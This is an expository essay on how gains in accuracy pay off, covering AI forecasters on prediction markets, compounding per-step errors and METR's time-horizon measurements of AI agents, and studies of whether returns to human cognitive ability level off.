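In a contest, the value of accuracy depends on how accurate the competitors are. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 10,000 questions, their errors are independent, and the one with more right answers wins $1 million. If both are right 90% of the time, each has an even chance of winning. If one improves to 91%, that forecaster's chance rises to about 99%, so the extra percentage point is worth almost half a million dollars. If the other then reaches 91% too, the chances are even again, as they would be if both improved to 99%.

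A forecaster with a small lead in accuracy wins less often when luck has more effect on the result. With 1,000 questions instead of 10,000, the forecaster with 91% accuracy would win about 78% of the time.

In investment, too, better prediction is worth less when rivals also have it. Stanford's business school describes a simulation in which an AI analyst adjusted the holdings of investment funds and increased their returns sixfold over 30 years. Much of that gain came from giving the AI to one team in a past market where no rival had anything like it. If all the funds had used the same analyst, they would have competed to buy the same shares, raising prices until little of the advantage remained.

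By Kelly's mathematics, if a market sets the odds and charges no fees, a bettor's growth per bet equals the market's log loss minus the bettor's own. FutureEval scores measure the same quantity in different units. If the professionals in those tournaments could have bet on each question in turn at the AI team's probabilities, their 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 would have increased their money by about 22% per question. The 0.26-point lead that Wilson reports for the summer of 2026 would have increased it by about 0.3% per question, even though the professionals may have been just as accurate as before.

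### AI traders on prediction markets

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the probability traders give the event. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their stake. They lost much less on Polymarket, about 1% on average over the last four weeks, but they also traded less there and could choose from the whole exchange instead of a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had chosen better markets or found better prices.

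In the Polymarket results, the share of winning bets was a poor guide to profit. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled positions and still lost 1.85% of its money, while Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.09%. The numbers of bets were small, but this pattern is plausible because profit also depends on the price of each contract. A contract bought for 99 cents will almost always win but earns only one cent when it does, while contracts bought for 20 cents can be profitable overall even if most of them lose.

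Trading costs made profit even harder. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices on these markets is often two to five cents. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past trading on Kalshi and found that frequent trading that ignored fees could do badly, but simple strategies that accounted for fees could remain competitive when prices were volatile.

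*Prediction Arena* tested general-purpose models with a web search tool and a place to keep notes. Companies that build AI specifically for forecasting report much better results. Alexander relays two founders' accounts from June 2026. One, from Preseen, said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other said their company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes them, but both founders have something to sell, and founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

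Preseen's figure is more plausible than it sounds. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. A trader who sized bets by Kelly's rule and was right 60% of the time at even odds would need about 540 bets, or two or three a day for seven months. Being right that often against a market price would be an achievement, but it wouldn't require extraordinary foresight.

FutureSearch's stock market figure comes from what it calls a paper portfolio, meaning that it recorded the trades without making them. The company forecast the whole S&P 500 on 5 August 2025, then tracked a portfolio that bet on the most undervalued companies and against the most overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio was beating the market at an annual rate of 21%, after adjusting for risk. Its average return was 3.1 times its yearly variability, a ratio that luck would rarely produce over nine months if this was the only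 portfolio the company tried. However, the result doesn't account for the effect that large real purchases would have on prices.

### How far the profits could grow

Preseen's rate of growth could not have continued for long. Another seven months like the first would have turned $2 million into about $114 billion. Kalshi's trading volume was $10 billion in the first two weeks of June 2026, according to *Kalshi年化营收突破20亿美元* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites the data firm Artemis. At that pace, all trading on the exchange over seven months would come to about $150 billion, and a trader's profits can only come from what others lose. Bet size would become a problem much sooner. With $2 million, the 60% trader in the calculation above should stake $400,000 at a time, and would have to find people to take the other side without moving the price.

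Much of the volume is also in markets where AI forecasters expect no advantage. According to the same report, sports make up about 70% of Kalshi's trading. In February 2026 FutureSearch described a system that skipped sports and cryptocurrency, where specialised traders have better data, and questions whose answers insiders might know. June was an unusually busy month, with basketball finals and the World Cup, but if Kalshi kept up that pace for a year, trading outside sports would come to about $78 billion. A forecaster who accounted for 1% of that and made an average profit of 5% would earn about $39 million, which would be a very good income for a small company but little compared with the cost of developing a leading AI model.

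Profits from a single event can be smaller than the publicity suggests. In November 2026, CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* said that the top 1% of accounts had taken 91% of the profits from bets on the elections, roughly $23 million. Even a forecaster who had won all the profits would have made only about $25 million from a national election. More than half of all accounts lost money. One would expect this split if profits depend on predicting better than other bettors, though luck and inside information can also produce it.

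Stock markets are so much larger than Polymarket, which FutureSearch calls "a tiny minnow" by comparison, that an AI could trade far more money in them before its own trades erased its advantage. But they also have many more well-funded competitors, who can buy access to the same AI models. Once several equally accurate forecasters trade against one another, prices should settle near their shared estimate, and each will earn little more than the cost of its research. The gain in accuracy would then mainly benefit those who use the prices to make other decisions, such as a company choosing where to build a factory.

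## How fewer errors per step lengthen the tasks a system can finish

In a long task, one mistake can spoil everything that comes after it. If an accountant carries a wrong figure forward from the first page, every later total will be wrong. In work like this, a small rise in step accuracy, the chance of getting one step right, can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can finish.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the size of this effect from two assumptions. Every step has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before it, and the system never repairs a mistake, so any error fails the whole task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p*^*t*. To find the length *H* that the system completes with success rate *s*, set *p*^*H* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

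*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For example, if *p* is 99% and *s* is 50%, *H* is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 80% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When errors are rare, −ln(*p*) almost equals the error rate, so the task length a system can finish half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Each extra nine of per-step accuracy therefore multiplies that length by ten. In DragonGod's insurance example, by contrast, each extra nine was worth a tenth as much as the one before.

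The last column of the table shows that someone whose only task has 100 steps gains 37 percentage points from the second nine, 54 from the third and 9 from the fourth, so returns level off much as they did for the insurer. Returns keep growing only for someone with longer and longer tasks worth finishing.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to explain how progress can look slow by one measure and fast by another. As step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, the length of task a system can finish with 50% success doubles each time, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. An observer who tracked only step accuracy would see gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 percentage points and might conclude that progress was ending. Sinha and colleagues argue that task length may be a better guide to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

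The AI researcher Yann LeCun, from whom Sinha and colleagues took their assumptions, used the same mathematics to reach a pessimistic conclusion. He argued in 2023 that language models are "doomed" because their errors compound. Whether the formula supports optimism or pessimism depends on how far step accuracy can rise and on whether the two assumptions hold.

### Adding up numbers

To test the formula, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

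All the models except the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

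Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the assumption of constant step accuracy was wrong. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, apparently because the text had grown longer. The more mistakes they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but their accuracy still fell after a faulty one.

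Self-conditioning cannot shorten the task length given by the formula, because under the formula the first mistake already fails the task. It matters in tasks where a system can still recover, because an early mistake makes further mistakes more likely during the recovery.

Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason this way were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

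Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the formula applied exactly, step accuracy would be 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points, although GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers.

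The task involves adding numbers, which a spreadsheet can also do, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of AI agents, in which models search the web, shop online or act in a simulated household.

### The same steps inside a longer task

If step accuracy were constant, a model would do equally well on the first 24 steps of a task whether or not more steps followed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Zhao ran the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B eight times on each version of 100 chains.

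The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three more comparisons on new chains gave gaps of 10 to 14 percentage points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

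Failures also became more common as a run went on. At a constant failure rate, the chance of finishing all 48 steps would be the square of the chance of finishing the first 24. In Zhao's first experiment, the share of complete runs was about 50 percentage points lower than that. For gpt-oss-20b on 96 steps, the shortfall was 13 points. The length formula would therefore have overestimated how long a chain these models could finish if it used accuracy measured on short chains.

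### How METR measures the length of real tasks

Most real work doesn't come in countable steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. This method, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has become the most widely used way of tracking how much AI systems can do on their own. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

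Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. According to an analysis of the method by METR (2026), the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*m*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *m* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/*m*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *m* is 1.

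A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. The horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people timed on them have no prior knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

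### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. It assumes that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. The model's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. A model with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

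This is the length formula with minutes in place of steps. Using minutes means nobody has to decide what counts as a step, because a one-hour task carries the same risk whether someone divides it into six parts or sixty. The formula also explains how a system can manage one day's work but not two. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of succeeding at both.

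Ord's model predicts how much the horizon shrinks when a user needs greater reliability. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 15%, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Closing the 69-fold gap takes about six doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, models reach a given horizon at 99% reliability about three and a half years after earlier models reached it at 50%.

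METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon was therefore about 25% of the 50% horizon, instead of the 32% Ord predicted, which he considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That is about 17% to 25% of the 50% horizon, which is below Ord's prediction across the whole range.

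People fit the model even less well. They succeeded about half the time on METR's 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the graph combined results from people of different ability.

### Do failure rates fall as a task goes on?

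Later analyses fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task. The curves' shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Zhao reports that Gus Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates fall as a task proceeds.

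For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means that more of the failures come early. The 99% horizon would be a 69th of the 50% horizon at a constant rate, about a 110th with a shape of 0.9, and about a 1,200th with a shape of 0.6. Someone who needs near-certainty could then trust the model only with very short tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

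Zhao objects that these curves cannot show what happens within a task, because long tasks and short tasks are different tasks. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 28% in the first hour to about 8% an hour between the fourth and the eighth, but it is constant within each task. The apparent drop occurs because almost all the successes at the longer lengths come from the easier kind of task.

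Zhao proves that if a model's 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a constant or even rising failure rate on each task. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites corrected for differences in difficulty between tasks and found that failure rates rose. But the correction had to assume that difficulty doesn't depend on a task's length, and a very similar assumption failed in Zhao's arithmetic experiments.

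When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, the model would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of what looks like random failure is therefore a fixed difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. This weakens the case for treating a long task as a series of small risks, at least for models and tasks like these. A model's time horizon can grow because it makes mistakes less often, but also because it has learned to do something it previously could not do at all.

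### Catching mistakes

In real work, people and AI systems often notice that something has gone wrong and fix it. Suppose a system gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and corrects 90% of those errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the length it completes at 50% success rises from 69 steps to 693. In general:

lasting error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

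Catching half of all errors doubles the length of the tasks a system can finish, and catching 99% multiplies it by a hundred. A developer can therefore cut the rate of uncaught errors tenfold without making any single step more accurate.

The calculation assumes that the system can find its errors and that its corrections do no harm. Suppose the checker also spoils one correct step in a thousand. Since almost all steps are correct, this adds about another 0.1% of lasting errors and halves the length of task the system can finish. A worse problem is that the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also keep the system from noticing it. If this is true of a tenth of its errors, further checking can never bring the lasting error rate below 0.1%. The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time suggest that such errors are common. Sinha and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote among several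 answers only slightly increased the length of the adding task that models could complete.

Outside evidence of failure helps a system repair its errors. In programming, a failed test or a crash can reveal a mistake even when the system believes its code is correct. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake. Models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. Error repair may therefore help systems finish longer tasks much more in programming than in work such as planning a merger, where a mistake may take months to show. It also cannot help with an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

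### How fast time horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the longest 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling times for different periods.

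| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for models before 2023. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while a doubling time of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Part of the faster pace came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, so the measured growth between them was faster. But growth on the original tasks was also faster in the more recent periods.

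On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment.

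The strongest models are the hardest to measure because they can do almost every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of them. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

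Small choices can change such an estimate a lot. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the record. Failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks, and removing them made it steeper. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate to about seven hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public tasks in machine learning research. Random errors in the human times probably also inflate the estimates for the strongest models, though METR could only narrow the amount to between zero and 60%.

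The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but the reanalysis did not test for this possible bias.

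The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so METR's trend probably overstates their progress in those years relative to their later progress.

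### Why growth has outpaced the scaling laws

The length formula relates length to accuracy, but developers pay for computing power. Doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If step errors fell as slowly as total loss did in Kaplan and colleagues' fit, with its exponent of 0.05, this would take about a million times as much computing power, and ten times as much would lengthen tasks by 12%. If they fell like the loss above the floor, with an exponent of 0.178, doubling the length would take about 50 times as much computing power, and ten times as much would lengthen tasks by 51%. Returns to computing power would still diminish steeply, even though each added nine of accuracy multiplied the length by ten.

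Sinha and colleagues suggest that continued investment in computing power might be worthwhile because small gains in accuracy compound. Their formula alone cannot establish this, since it leaves out the cost of those gains. Their results on model size are some evidence for this, but they come from two families of fairly small models on one simple task.

The horizons that METR measured have grown much faster than either exponent implies. In the January 2026 revision, they rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 91 times as long, in two years and eight months. Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that effective computing power was growing about twelvefold a year. With an exponent of 0.178, that growth would have cut step errors by about 70% over the period and made horizons only about three times as long, so the remaining factor of almost 30 must come from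 something else.

Reinforcement learning is probably part of the explanation. It trains models directly on finishing tasks, so it can reduce the errors that make them fail without changing their average loss on ordinary text much. METR's tasks suit this training well because a program can score them.

Longer reasoning also contributed. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers at once, but R1, its reasoning version, could add more than 100. Better error repair would help too. If a model went from catching none of its errors to catching 96% of them, that change alone would account for most of the unexplained growth. Models may also take bigger steps. METR notes that AI agents use fewer actions than people and often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually. If one step replaces ten and is no more likely to go wrong than any one of them,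 the system has a tenth as many chances to fail.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, and they may not continue at the same pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending on computing power. Ord had given the same reason for thinking the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. The November results, as Newsroom America describes them, don't show such a slowdown on tasks that a program can score, but a slowdown could be hard to see at first. If the doubling time lengthened from three months to six, horizons after half a year would be half as long as on the old trend, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to hide a difference of that size.

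## What differences in ability between people show

Psychologists have measured people's cognitive ability for more than a century, and some have followed the people they tested for decades. Their results show whether greater ability keeps bringing greater achievement within the human range. The psychologist Stewart-Williams rejects the popular belief that the benefits stop at an IQ of about 120. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, which puts 120 in roughly the top 9%.

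### Achievement within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, has followed thousands of gifted children into adulthood. They took the SAT, a university entrance test, by the age of 13 because tests for their own age were too easy to tell them apart. Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts*, describe what 2,329 of them had achieved more than 25 years later. All were in the top 1% of ability, and the researchers divided them into quarters by score.

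The five outcomes were a doctorate, a scientific or technical publication, a literary publication, a patent and an income in the top 5% of Americans. The odds of each were between 2.3 and 5 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter. For example, tripling the odds raises a 10% chance to 25%.

Degrees don't fully explain the difference. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared participants with the same highest degree, 1,586 people in all. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. To check whether high scorers had simply gone to better graduate schools, the researchers separated the 240 participants who had attended a top-15 school from 766 who had gone elsewhere.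 High scorers achieved more in both groups.

A reader of Stewart-Williams's essay pointed to another criticism, by the writer Erik Hoel. In one study from the project, 95% of participants had used some form of accelerated schooling, so the study is limited as evidence of what gifted children achieve without such help. Accelerated schooling would explain the gap between the quarters only if the highest scorers received more or better help than the others.

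Returns to ability also continue beyond the top 1%. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 320 people from the authors' own project and 259 from a programme at Duke University. In the first group 44% earned doctorates and 15% held patents, and in the second 37% and 9% did, compared with under 2% and 1% of the population. Both groups were more accomplished in their work than participants from the top 1% as a whole.

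Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier researchers found thresholds because their studies could not have detected continued gains. A fair test needs a measure of ability hard enough to distinguish among the most able people, a large sample, rare achievements as outcomes, and enough time for people to reach them. If a study counts only whether people finished school, for example, almost everyone above a modest level of ability will look the same.

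### Looking for a threshold in the whole population

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, tested whether greater ability stops helping above some threshold. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life for 48,558 people from representative samples in four long-running American and British studies. They found no threshold and no disadvantage to high ability. A straight line relating ability to an outcome accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the outcome, and allowing the line to bend added only 0.1 percentage points on average.

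A representative sample of that size contains only about 490 people from the top 1% and about five from the top 1 in 10,000, so levelling off only at the highest scores would hardly affect the result. The American project on gifted children covers that range and found no levelling off there either.

Job performance may be an exception. The website Clearer Thinking compared people with low, average and high IQs and found that ability predicted outcomes about equally well in all three groups, except for a score for being a good employee.

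### The Swedish plateau

The best-known evidence for a plateau concerns earnings. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,387 Swedish men, averaged over 11 years around the age of 40, with their scores on a military test taken at 18 or 19. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that it stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners, fewer than 600 men, scored slightly lower than those just below them.

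Cognitive ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

Studies in Finland and Norway soon found the opposite. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used Finnish military tests and earnings at the same ages. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked much alike for the lower 90% of earners, but the Finnish curve was steeper above that. The average test score was at the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1% of earners. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), then studied more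 than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than middling earners, and the curve was steepest at the top.

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö calls the difference a mystery, but suggests that more of the income of top Swedish earners may count as capital gains instead of wages, or that future top earners in Sweden put less effort into the test. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* notes that in the Swedish data, average ability still rises with wages among men 20 years into their careers. The plateau might reflect the lower pay of able men still early in their careers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Terviö looked at the same ages as the Swedish study, and using only ages 35 to 40 made little difference in Finland.

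The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger, and their results agree with each other, so the plateau is probably specific to Sweden or the Swedish data rather than a general rule about high earners.

### How a plateau could coexist with continued returns

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra ability stops raising wages, because Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each wage, not the average wage of people at each level of ability.

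Suppose a country has 1,000 exceptionally able people and 100,000 who are able. An exceptional person has a 5% chance of getting a well-paid job and an able person has a 0.5% chance, so 50 exceptional people and 500 able people get one. If only luck or family connections then determine who moves up to the highest salaries, a tenth of each group might do so, or 5 exceptional people and 50 able people. One in eleven people is exceptional at both levels of pay, so average ability is the same at both. An exceptional person is still ten times as likely as an able one to reach the highest salaries.

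When luck affects success, the most successful people can even be less able, on average, than those just below them. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people gain little from this because they nearly always succeed anyway, while moderately skilled people with a lucky start can gain a lot. Because there are far more moderately skilled people, they make up most of the extreme successes. Keuschnigg and colleagues expected cognitive ability to plateau among top earners for reasons like these, and because some people benefit from a rich or well-connected family.

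Selection has a similar effect within a profession. Law firms and hospitals turn away most people with low scores, and those they accept despite a lower score often have some other strength, such as persistence or social skill. Ability then predicts performance less well among people already in the job, even if more ability would help any one of them. In Terviö's data, the middle half of test scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations among men with below-median earnings and only 0.9 among the top 1% of earners.

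DragonGod's insurance example measured real-world capability in money, which would miss much of what able scientists contribute. A mathematician who proves an important theorem may earn less than a competent corporate lawyer. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents in which Aghion and colleagues found that about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median.

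### Test scores are rankings

An IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people. Test designers convert the number of correct answers into a position on a bell curve, so a score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, and 145 means better than about 99.9%. This procedure doesn't ensure that the step from 130 to 145 represents as much additional ability as the step from 100 to 115.

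Brown and colleagues' straight line therefore doesn't establish constant returns to ability. The same results would show diminishing returns on a scale that spread the highest scores further apart, and increasing returns on one that pushed them closer together. Lewis's objection to indexes of AI ability applies here too. But stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the order of the scores, so the finding that people with higher scores tend to do better, even near the top, doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

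The four quarters in the American project had average SAT scores of 858, 966, 1,056 and 1,231. The gap between the top two quarters is 175 points, compared with 108 and 90 for the first two gaps. A graph that spaces the quarters evenly will therefore make the returns at the top look steeper than a graph spaced by SAT score would.

Coarse scores can also hide differences. The Swedish military reported ability in nine bands, and *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age* reports that the top band covers IQs above about 126, so someone who ranks 1 in 25 is in the same band as someone who ranks 1 in 10,000. This coarseness probably doesn't explain the plateau, though, because Terviö found that much finer scores barely changed the Finnish curve.

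### The human range may be narrow

Everyone in these studies has a human brain and has had at most a few decades to learn. AI systems vary far more in the resources that go into them. Each generation of GPT models uses about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as the last. The gap in ability between an average person and the most able 1 in 10,000 could therefore be a small part of the range that AI systems eventually cover.

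If so, the human results cover only a short stretch of the curve. Returns that continue up to the most able people might still flatten soon after that point, and a plateau among people wouldn't rule out large gains for a system far beyond them. Where AI has overtaken people, as in chess, the AI's results are better evidence than any study of human ability.

Some of the returns to human ability also come from institutions, because high test scores help people get into universities and then into jobs where they can publish or invent. Park and colleagues' comparison of people with the same degree removes some but not all of this effect. An AI system's opportunities depend instead on what developers choose to train it on and what customers trust it with.

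### A few exceptional scientists or many competent ones

People who doubt the importance of exceptional scientists argue that most useful innovation comes from gradual improvements to existing products, and that fifty competent chemists will produce more of these than one genius. They also ask whether any company would pay one engineer fifty times its average engineer's salary. Others reply that gradual improvements depend on earlier breakthroughs, and that pay is a poor guide because discoverers often keep little of the value they create. Some take the middle view that a few exceptional people with many competent assistants achieve more than a slightly larger number of exceptional people working alone.

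The number of competent scientists needed to match an exceptional one depends on the problem's difficulty. Suppose success follows the S-shaped curve from the betting example, and the exceptional scientist's odds of solving any given problem within a year are 111 times the competent scientist's.

| Problem | Exceptional scientist's chance | Competent scientist's chance | Competent scientists needed to match |
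|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% | 90% | 3 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.1% | 105 |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 0.0009% | 111 |

The number of competent scientists needed rises steeply at first but never exceeds 111, however hard the problem becomes. This assumes that they fail independently of one another. If the same training or assumptions keep them all from finding the answer, hiring more of them won't help, just as repeated attempts didn't help GPT-5 with the tasks it always failed. Credit for discoveries, however, can exaggerate the difference in ability, because it usually goes to whoever is first, even by a small margin.

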